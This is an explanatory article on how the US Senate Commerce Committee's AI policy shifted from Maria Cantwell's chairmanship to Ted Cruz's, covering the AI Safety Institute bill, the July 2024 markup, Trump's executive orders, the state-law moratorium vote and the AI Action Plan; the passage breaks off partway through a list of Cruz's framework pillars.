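# How the US Senate Commerce Committee's AI policy changed from Cantwell's chairmanship to Cruz's

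## The committee and its AI agenda under Cantwell, to December 2024

The US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee) handles much of the Senate's legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired it from February 2021 to January 2025, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, has chaired it since. Under Cantwell, the committee's main AI bills would have written into law a federal institute for testing advanced AI and its work on voluntary safety standards. Under Cruz, the committee turned to lighter regulation, overriding state AI laws, and competition with China, in line with President Donald Trump's administration. By December 2026, safety legislation had returned to the Senate's agenda, and Democrats had won the majority that takes over in January 2027.

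### What the committee controls

Senate rules assign subjects to each committee. The *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) lists the Commerce Committee's 19 subjects, which include the Coast Guard and sports. AI falls under communications, interstate commerce, consumer products and services, technology policy, and standards and measurement. Under these rules, the committee writes laws for and oversees much of the Commerce Department, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary technical standards. It also oversees the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission, and it votes on presidents' nominees to both commissions. The Banking Committee handles export controls on AI chips.

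A committee's chair leads its majority members, and the ranking member leads the minority. The chair schedules hearings and decides whether and when a bill gets a markup (a meeting at which members amend bills and vote on sending them to the full Senate). A ranking member has staff, speaking time and the right to offer amendments, but cannot put a bill on the agenda. In practice the two bargain, because a ranking member can make a markup very long. Shortly before the AI markup of July 2024, Axios reported that Cantwell and Cruz were still negotiating over which bills to take up, and that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. Cantwell's side held 14 seats to the Republicans' 13, so one defection could defeat a bill that every Republican opposed.

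A committee vote is an early step in passing a bill. The chair must then formally report the bill, which puts it on the Senate's calendar, and the majority leader decides whether it reaches the floor. The Senate can act quickly by unanimous consent, but any one senator can block that. Otherwise, the bill needs days of floor time and usually 60 votes. The House must also pass the same text and the president must sign it, and any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start again. Of the 501 bills that came to the committee in 2023 and 2024, seven that it had sent on became law as stand-alone acts, while about 60 became law wholly or partly inside other legislation.

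### The Biden AI order and an institute without a statute

The executive branch acted first, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Biden AI order, on October 30, 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. NIST had to extend two of its guides to cover generative AI: its guide to secure software development and its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It also had to set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails.

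The order placed one binding requirement on developers. Companies training the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their red-team tests had found. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies did not need permission to release a model.

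The order did not name a safety institute, but two days later the Commerce Department announced one within NIST to carry out much of this work. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) took shape in early 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, its initial remit covered measurement research, safety evaluations of models, and guidelines on risk and on detecting synthetic content. A department can set up such an office under its existing powers, and a later administration can close it or change its purpose just as easily. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the Biden AI order. MeriTalk judged AISI's existence beyond that year to be in some doubt unless Congress authorized it.

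### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Cantwell responded by introducing S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on April 18, 2024. Her main partner was Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. The cosponsors eventually included three more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, and the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

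The version that the committee approved required NIST to establish AISI within 90 days. The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment" of AI systems. It would assess systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. It would also support red-teaming, publish advice on protecting the computers used for training, work on ways to label and detect synthetic content, and check whether tests already used in industry and academia worked. A consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups would advise it at least quarterly.

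The testbeds, facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing, were the more ambitious part. NIST and the Department of Energy would run a joint program for seven years, using the department's national laboratories, which have supercomputers and classified facilities that NIST lacks. The program would prioritize security vulnerabilities, including those connected with autonomous cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Vendors of foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) could submit their models for testing. The laboratories would charge for their help, and the bill authorized no new money for AISI.

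None of this was binding on developers. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement power, and its testbed section expressly did not require anyone to disclose information. A company could decline to submit its model, ignore the guidance and still release the product. S. 4178 was weaker on this point than the Biden AI order because it did not include the order's reporting duty.

The committee's rewrite also made the bill milder than Cantwell's original. It changed the practices AISI would develop from ones for "safe" development and use of AI, as in the April text, to ones for "reliable and secure" development and use. It removed guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm and research to benchmark bias in foundation models. New clauses shielded companies' confidential submissions from public-records requests, barred entities controlled by governments such as China's from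 using AISI's resources, and kept China out of the bill's international standards coalitions until it met its World Trade Organization commitments. The rewrite kept the requirement that Congress's auditors study federal rules that impede AI innovation.

Republican sponsors therefore had plenty in the bill to promote. In *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the committee's announcement of the vote, Blackburn emphasized Oak Ridge, the national laboratory in her state, and the study of regulatory barriers. Young stressed voluntary standards that would keep a "fertile environment for AI innovation."

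Industry also supported the bill. Two days before the markup, more than 45 technology organizations, companies and safety advocacy groups wrote to the committee's leaders, in a letter that the committee publicized in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They argued that without a body like AISI, the United States would cede leadership to countries already developing their own AI metrics and standards. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, counted OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the endorsers. Voluntary government tests would appeal to large developers because they can build customers' trust at little cost. Cruz saw the industry's support as evidence against the bill.

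### The markup of July 31, 2024

Cantwell pulled S. 4178 and other bills from a markup planned for May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). On July 11, she told reporters that she wanted to take up AI bills and a national privacy bill together at the end of the month, Axios reported in *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). The committee took up the AI bills on July 31 without the privacy bill, on an agenda of 33 bills and two nominations. Of the committee's 11 markups in that Congress, only this one included AI legislation.

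The committee approved ten AI bills. The votes below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the session (2024), and the sponsors' names come from DLA Piper.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would have done | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young | Put AISI into law; create testbeds | Voice |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Heinrich, Young | Build a shared national computing resource for AI research | 19–7 |
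| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Hickenlooper, Capito | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems | Voice |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune, Klobuchar | Set transparency and risk-assessment duties for the highest-impact uses | Voice |
| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Cantwell, Moran | Fund scholarships and fellowships in AI and quantum technology | Voice |
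| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Luján, Thune | Coordinate federal AI testbeds | Voice, in a block |
| Promoting US Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Warner, Blackburn | Support US participation in writing AI standards | Voice, in a block |
| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Cantwell, Moran | Produce training materials for small firms | Voice, in a block |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) | Cruz, Klobuchar | Criminalize publishing intimate images without consent, AI-made ones included; make platforms remove them | Voice, in a block |
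| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Young, Schatz | Run a public information campaign | Voice, in a block |

S. 4178 passed by voice vote, which records no names, so its passage is weak evidence of how many Republicans supported it. Of the ten bills, only the CREATE AI Act had a recorded tally. Even if all 14 members on the majority side voted for it, at least five Republicans must have done so too.

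The bill in the package that came closest to a mandatory AI safety rule was from a Republican, John Thune. According to Transformer, his S. 3312 would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. The law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that only the TAKE IT DOWN Act would change substantive law, but this is hard to reconcile with its summary of Thune's bill, which lists reporting obligations for AI that helps decide on housing, jobs, credit and health care. Thune became majority leader the following January, so the July package reflected the priorities of a leading Republican as well as those of Democrats.

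### Cruz's amendments

Cruz's most sweeping amendment would have replaced S. 4178 entirely. According to Axios's description before the session, it would have frozen for ten years any AI regulation resulting from the Biden AI order or the AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles the White House published in 2022. Congress would also have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The freeze applied only to federal rules, unlike the better-known ten-year proposal of 2025, which targeted the states. Other amendments, according to DLA Piper, would have removed AISI from the bill and barred the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress.

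Press accounts disagree about what happened to these proposals. DLA Piper described Cruz's series of amendments as unsuccessful, and Axios also reported failures, including an attempt to get rid of the Biden AI order. Transformer wrote that several had passed, and MeriTalk wrote that at least one had. The text that Cantwell later reported to the Senate on the committee's behalf resolves most of the disagreement. It keeps AISI, in section 101, and contains neither a ten-year freeze nor a congressional veto over Commerce Department rules. But section 304 is the amendment against "equitable" AI design, so that one succeeded. The text does not show which senator proposed each provision, so Transformer's claim that several passed is possible but unconfirmed.

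Section 304 would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to direct every federal agency not to require, recommend, promote or encourage any of 13 listed ideas. The first nine closely follow a 2020 order by President Trump against "divisive concepts" in workplace training, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Under the other four, which are about AI, agencies could not suggest that developers design systems "in an equitable way" to prevent disparate impacts, meaning outcomes that fall harder on one protected group even if nobody intends it. Agencies also could not suggest changing training data for that purpose or assessing a system for such effects before release, or promote federal review of developers' data for bias or misinformation.

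The provision restricted agencies and left companies free to do all these things on their own, but it was still very broad. IT Brew quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, as saying that it gutted the Biden AI order, the White House budget office's guidance on AI and any future federal action. This seems right for the parts of those documents that deal with discrimination, because section 304 covered every agency and even recommendations. It would not have affected the order's reporting requirement for developers, or tests for cyber and biological risks.

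Cantwell, a Democrat, accepted the amendment rather than give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress," a committee spokesperson told the news site FedScoop in a statement that IT Brew reprinted. The spokesperson said she knew there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation," and added that Cruz did not support developing AI in ways that protect consumers from harm. Her decision made sense only if Democrats could remove the section at a later stage of the bill.

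Cruz's objections to the bill went beyond bias. He told the committee that the bill took Biden's directions to NIST and codified "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology companies. In his opening statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the process regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer the regulator. He argued that well-connected companies exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which hurts small competitors and drives innovation to China. He wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted," and offered his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the model.

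He was partly right about codification. The April text gave AISI the task of producing a companion to NIST's secure-software guide, in almost the same words as Biden's AI order, and the bill's purpose was to let the institute outlive a change of president. But the committee's rewrite removed that task, and the bill never included the order's compulsory part. S. 4178 would have preserved Biden's institute and some of its voluntary work, but it would not have created a regulatory regime.

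At the July 11 hearing, in *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, Cruz questioned whether such guidance was really voluntary, referring to "supposedly-optional" best practices. Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force. For example, Colorado's AI act, which the governor had signed that May, gave companies a legal defense if they followed NIST's risk framework and corrected their own violations. But the same objection applies to nearly everything NIST does, yet Cruz praised another bill on the agenda, S. 3849, that would have had NIST promote American participation in AI standards.

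Cantwell defended the bill on competition, the issue Cruz had raised. According to DLA Piper, she put the possible gain to the American economy at up to $3.8 trillion every ten years, and pointed to the billions China was investing in AI to strengthen its economy and national security. Both leaders wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about whether a government testing institute would help.

### Why the bills died

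Schumer had talked of attaching AI provisions to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress always passes, and Tony Samp, DLA Piper's head of AI policy, told Axios that November and December had "always been the window for eventual compromise on AI legislation." Then Trump won the November election and Republicans won the Senate. The defense bill passed in December without a provision writing AISI into law. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 on December 18, four and a half months after the markup, and the Government Publishing Office's entry for the bill lists no later action. She reported Thune's S. 3312 the same day, and it went no further either.

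Cruz, committee Democrats and outside lawyers explained the bills' difficulties differently. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024), Cruz said at the time of the markup that he would oppose the bills as regulatory overreach unless the sponsors amended them before they reached the floor. He also expected Trump, if elected, to rescind the Biden AI order. Committee Democrats complained of delay and of amendments meant to provoke. Outside lawyers mostly cited a lack of time. In August, Mintz was already calling passage unlikely, with an election coming and few working days left.

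Lack of time cannot fully explain why S. 4178 failed. On December 3, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, the Senate took up Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, with Schumer offering the final text on Cruz's behalf, and passed it by voice vote the same day. The bill needed almost no floor time because nobody objected. Cruz had declared his opposition to S. 4178, and once the election put him in line to become chair, he only had to wait. Time still mattered, since even the TAKE IT DOWN Act failed to get through the House before the Congress ended and became law only in 2025. S. 4178 never got a floor vote, so how much of its failure was due to Cruz and how much to a late start is a matter of judgment, but the election removed any reason for opponents to compromise.

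When the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, it had still not passed a law authorizing the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The executive order that AISI had been set up to carry out was revoked 17 days later.

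## The change of chair and the end of the Biden AI order, January to June 2025

Cruz became chair in January 2025, with 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats on the committee, and Cantwell became ranking member. As chair, Cruz could decide which AI bills came to a vote. But the main changes to federal AI policy over the next five months came from the executive branch and did not need the committee's approval.

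### What the two orders changed

On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked the Biden AI order along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The AI order is listed between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank (Federal Register, 2025). Executive Order 14148's opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

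The revocation canceled Biden's instructions to federal agencies, including the one to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and test results. It left in place the guidance NIST had already published and the Defense Production Act, which a later president could use to demand the same reports again. A national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015 under an order that Biden's order had amended, also remained in effect. Trump confirmed this in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, which appears at the start of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

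The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed on January 23. Its stated policy, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this and told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden AI order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that stood in the way of the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

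Order 14179 placed no duties on AI developers and did not mention AISI. It kept two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI but gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise them. The administration also kept the chief AI officers Biden had placed in each agency, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A separate Biden order on AI infrastructure, signed six days before he left office, stayed in force until July, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

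### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), although AISI's guidance was voluntary.

Much of the work continued. CAISI remained within NIST, and its agreements with developers remained voluntary. As AISI had, it would test models for dangers to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." In written answers to the committee that spring, OpenAI described its partnership with AISI as focused on national security risks.

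The new tasks mostly concerned foreign competition. CAISI would assess the capabilities of rival countries' AI systems, check them for backdoors (hidden means of access), and track how widely other countries adopted them. It would also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The department's list omitted guidelines on detecting synthetic content, which had been part of AISI's initial remit. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. This fairly describes the stated purpose, though the testing itself changed less than the name.

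Lutnick could do all this by announcement because Congress had never passed a law defining AISI's purpose. S. 4178, Cantwell and Young's bill, would have put the institute's mission and main tasks into statute, including the work on synthetic content, and he would have needed Congress to remove them. Even then, a secretary could have chosen the institute's leaders and put its effort into the tasks he preferred. A later secretary could redirect CAISI as easily as Lutnick redirected AISI. The R Street Institute thought Congress might now find it easier to endorse CAISI, because the earlier fight had been over whether AISI should have regulatory powers.

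### How closely this matched what Cruz had wanted

The administration gave Cruz much of what he had sought as ranking member in 2024, though often in a weaker form.

| Cruz's aim in 2024 | The administration's action by June 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Get rid of the Biden AI order | Trump revoked it on January 20 |
| Freeze for ten years any federal AI regulation resulting from that order | Trump had agencies review such actions and drop those that conflicted with his policy, with no fixed freeze |
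| Require Congress's permission for major Commerce Department rules and for presidential regulation of AI | No equivalent; Trump made policy by executive order |
| Keep AISI out of the statute book | The Commerce Department kept the institute, with a new name and remit |
| Stop agencies from promoting "equitable" AI design | Trump called for AI free from "engineered social agendas" and told agencies to end "radical DEI ideology" |

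The largest gap is in the third row. Cruz had wanted limits that would bind any president, and those require legislation. A Democratic president could reverse both of Trump's orders in a day, as Trump had reversed Biden's.

The timing suggests that Cruz and Trump were acting on a position they already shared. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden AI order, and Cruz filed his amendments the same month. Cruz had also opposed Biden's "diffusion rule," which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, for months before Trump confirmed that he would rescind it. Cruz and Cantwell had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule. The idea of "demonstrable risks" also resembles Cruz's argument at the 2024 markup. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" but accepted that Congress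 could guard against cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

Once Trump was in office, the committee's Republican leaders supported his program. Cruz praised Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee for White House science adviser, at Kratsios's confirmation hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Story of the 21st Century*. In September 2025 Ted Budd, the Republican chair of the science subcommittee, credited Trump and Kratsios with strong leadership in repealing Biden's order, according to the committee.

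But some of the committee's Republicans started from a different position than Cruz. Young, Thune, Blackburn and Shelley Moore Capito had each led or cosponsored 2024 bills to give NIST more work on AI testing or standards, some of which Cruz had called the start of European-style regulation. These differences were still visible at the committee's first big AI hearing under Cruz.

### The hearing of May 8, 2025

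Cruz called the hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four led companies that stood to gain from lighter rules. Axios (2025) summarized their request as "minimal regulation and maximum government support." The support they wanted included faster permits, more electricity and visas for skilled workers.

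Cruz based his case on the 1990s. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that Congress chose light regulation when it deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and that investment and productivity then boomed. Europe, he said, regulated heavily, and the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, was now more than 50 percent larger. He added that only 6 percent of global funding for AI startups went to firms in the European Union. He argued that Biden's order had moved the United States toward Europe's approach and inspired similar bills in the states. He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox and prevent "needless state overregulation."

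Cruz's comparison is weaker than he made it sound. He attributed Europe's lag to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so the gap does not isolate the effect of technology rules. The 1998 moratorium dealt with taxes, not product safety. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the internet had no regulatory sandbox in the 1990s. Smith offered a precedent more awkward for Cruz. He said that the United States never passed a national privacy law, and that most American companies of any size now follow Europe's rules at home because it is more efficient. If he is right, American companies can end up following European rules when the United States passes none of its own.

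Altman gave Cruz better evidence, saying that OpenAI staff had a running joke about announcing new products as "not available in the EU" because of the long process a model has to go through there before release.

Cantwell also cited the early internet, but for its shared technical standards. She argued that protocols such as HTTP and TCP/IP had let companies move faster, and that NIST could help do the same for AI. When she asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith added that industry usually writes standards first and NIST adopts them later, and Cantwell accepted this. Cruz replied that "standards" was often a code word for regulation.

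Young took Cantwell's side on this point. He asked whether other countries would go ahead with their own standards if the United States adopted none, and Smith agreed that the country had to "be in the game." Young thought this was consistent with Cruz's light touch. Cruz objected more broadly to government "guidance documents," which he had mocked in his opening statement as "something out of Orwell," and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them.

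Cantwell also wanted continued investment in the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university science. Two other Democrats, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Duckworth, attacked the administration's cuts to research. The witnesses were closer to the Democrats on this issue. Smith called the national laboratories and research universities the foundation of the country's technological leadership, and OpenAI later told Cantwell in writing that many of AI's core innovations had come from university labs with federal grants.

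### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman had earlier testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, on May 16, 2023. He proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities," according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He also suggested testing requirements for powerful models, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

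Two years later, Cruz asked Altman what would happen if America created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process" for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. The question was leading, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, objected that nobody on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. But a license to develop powerful models is a form of prior approval, so Altman was rejecting something very close to his own earlier proposal. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a "notable shift in posture."

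When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good." But he said he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." The R Street Institute attributed part of the industry's shift to the change of tone in Washington. ChatGPT had also grown to more than 500 million weekly users, and in January Altman had stood with Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project. Both gave him reasons to favor the administration's approach, though they do not prove that his stated reason was insincere.

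On specific measures, his positions were still close to the 2024 bills. He agreed with Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, the principle behind her bill with Thune. He told John Hickenlooper, who had sponsored the bill on outside evaluators, that external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. In written answers, OpenAI called its partnership with AISI "a good model" for voluntary work with the government. The industry support that Cantwell had relied on in 2024 remained, but the companies no longer emphasized it.

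Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman was unsure what a learning period meant, but all four witnesses favored a single federal approach. The idea soon led to the fight over a moratorium on state AI regulation.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the other 2024 bills

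The TAKE IT DOWN Act, led by Cruz and Klobuchar, advanced under both chairs. The committee approved it under Cantwell. In the new Congress, the full Senate took the bill from the committee by unanimous consent, without a new committee vote, and passed it on February 13, 2025. Klobuchar told the May hearing that the bill had passed both houses with the First Lady's support and was on its way to the president. She also said that more than 20 young people had killed themselves in one year because they feared the exposure of intimate images, and that AI now let people fake such images. The bill became law that month.

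The law's criminal penalties and its requirement that platforms remove content are binding, unlike the tests and advice in S. 4178. So Cruz was willing to impose binding rules when the harm was specific and already happening, although he objected to general oversight of AI developers even when it was voluntary.

Sponsors of the other bills had to start again, and some did. Luján reintroduced the TEST AI Act, on federal testbeds, on May 7. Young said at the hearing the next day that he was about to introduce his public awareness bill again. Cantwell told the committee that her bill with Young on NIST standards was something "we still need to do." She complained that seven of the committee's bills had become stuck at the end of 2024 because Cruz was not ready to negotiate with the House and Senate. (The committee had approved ten AI bills in all.)

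As ranking member, Cantwell could ask for votes on these bills but could not schedule them. By September, the White House had published the action plan that Order 14179 called for, and Kratsios came to the science subcommittee to discuss it. The Trump administration now supported parts of her agenda, and Cantwell thanked him for recommending work on NIST standards, a shared national resource for AI research, and AI education. She said the committee had already passed bills on all three, but they had been held up (Senate Commerce Committee, *U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell Q&A at Subcommittee Hearing*, 2025). She was still citing the votes of July 2024, which suggests that Cruz had not held new votes on those bills.

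## Overriding state laws and waiving federal rules, May 2025 to summer 2026

At his May 2025 hearing, Cruz asked the witnesses about a ten-year "learning period" for state AI rules. Five days later, on May 13, the House Energy and Commerce Committee began a 26-hour markup in which it approved a provision soon known as the moratorium. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. It was part of the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic program.

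The language came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House's AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. Obernolte told the committee that Congress had to get its "act together" and regulate AI in interstate commerce itself. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, thought a moratorium would guarantee further inaction. Democrats tried to remove the provision and lost, 24–29.

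### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to matters of spending and revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious connection to either. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that serves lawmakers in all 50 states, warned the House committee that the moratorium could break the rule.

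To solve this, Cruz released a Senate version on June 5 that tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new funding for the federal broadband grant program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that wanted a share of the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in R Street's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding* that this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule." He considered reconciliation the realistic route to preemption, if not the preferable one, and wanted Congress to follow up with a federal framework.

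But the new condition lost Cruz support in his own party. Some Republicans already objected because they valued their states' AI laws, and now they also worried about losing popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the provision the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Kratsios and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also supported it.

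### The five-year deal and the 99–1 vote

On June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a version that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws protecting children and artists, among others. But Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, called these exemptions meaningless because another clause would have denied them to any state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

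Cantwell focused on that phrase. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she argued that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law was not too burdensome, and that this would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. In the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. That act protects musicians in Tennessee, Blackburn's state, from AI imitations of their voices. The clause would not have struck down any of these laws outright. Its effect would have depended largely on how courts interpreted "undue," and a company facing a large damages claim would have had a strong reason to raise the question in court.

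Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. Her main reasons were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, as quoted in the IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She listed online privacy and deepfake bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had passed such laws instead.

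According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn, Cantwell, Maine Republican Susan Collins and Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey filed an amendment to remove the moratorium on the evening of June 30. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4.

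Cruz was among the 99 senators who voted to strike the provision. He blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the compromise, which he said Trump had called "a terrific agreement." He also said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Nobody can check that claim, because he withdrew the compromise before a vote. The Senate voted on the ten-year version after its sponsor had given up on it. The tally therefore exaggerates opposition to preemption in general, though it does show that almost no senator would defend the ten-year version once the compromise had failed.

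### The argument over a patchwork

Cruz argued for preemption on the grounds that companies cannot build a national product under 50 sets of rules, some of which conflict, and that the delay helps China. The number of state laws gave this argument some force. According to Reason, nearly 100 state AI laws were in effect in mid-2025, and nearly 1,000 proposals were pending. Kratsios added that a patchwork of state laws favors big technology companies, which have "armies of lawyers" to meet each state's rules. This is plausible, since a small firm must spread compliance costs over fewer sales. Yet some of the largest companies pressed hardest for the moratorium. Although they can afford to comply with 50 sets of rules more easily than a startup can, they would still prefer one set or none.

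Cantwell called the House text "probably too broad" and said Congress should set national standards without blocking all activity in the states. A coalition of Democratic state lawmakers invoked the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. They added that Washington had failed to act. Republican governors also fought the provision, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called its removal a "monumental win" for them. A group of parents whose children had died because of online harms also lobbied senators to strike the provision.

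Most of these opponents could have accepted some federal override. They disagreed with Cruz mainly about the order. He wanted to stop the states from regulating AI first and write federal rules later, and they doubted that the federal rules would ever come. Blackburn's list of failed bills was good evidence for that doubt.

### The AI Action Plan and Cruz's five pillars

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, three weeks after the vote. The plan covers innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships, and Trump signed an executive order on each of them the same day. One order set rules against ideological bias in the AI the government buys, the second sped up permits for data centers, and the third promoted exports of American chips, models and applications as a package. The plan also told agencies to set up regulatory sandboxes and, in Cruz's summary, to limit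 federal funding for states that are "unduly restrictive of AI."

Kratsios defended the plan before the science subcommittee on September 10, in a hearing the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). He said the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020, but that the gap had narrowed significantly by 2024. He also said that if other countries did not adopt American technology now, their developers would build applications on rivals' models and chips. Cantwell largely agreed about exports and proposed a "technology NATO" of like-minded countries. Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the administration was undermining its own plan by canceling more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants.

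Cruz asked Kratsios whether the country could beat China without legislation. Kratsios said there was "only so much" the executive branch could do alone. He pointed to Trump's first AI order, in 2019, much of which Congress wrote into law the following year.

That morning Cruz had released his own legislative framework. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* described its five pillars:

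- Innovation and growth: a federal regulatory sandbox, faster permits for infrastructure, and access to government data for training models.
- Free speech: an end to government censorship, new AI goals for NIST, and resistance to foreign censorship of Americans.
- No "patchwork": federal standards that would probably override state laws, and opposition to excessive foreign regulation.
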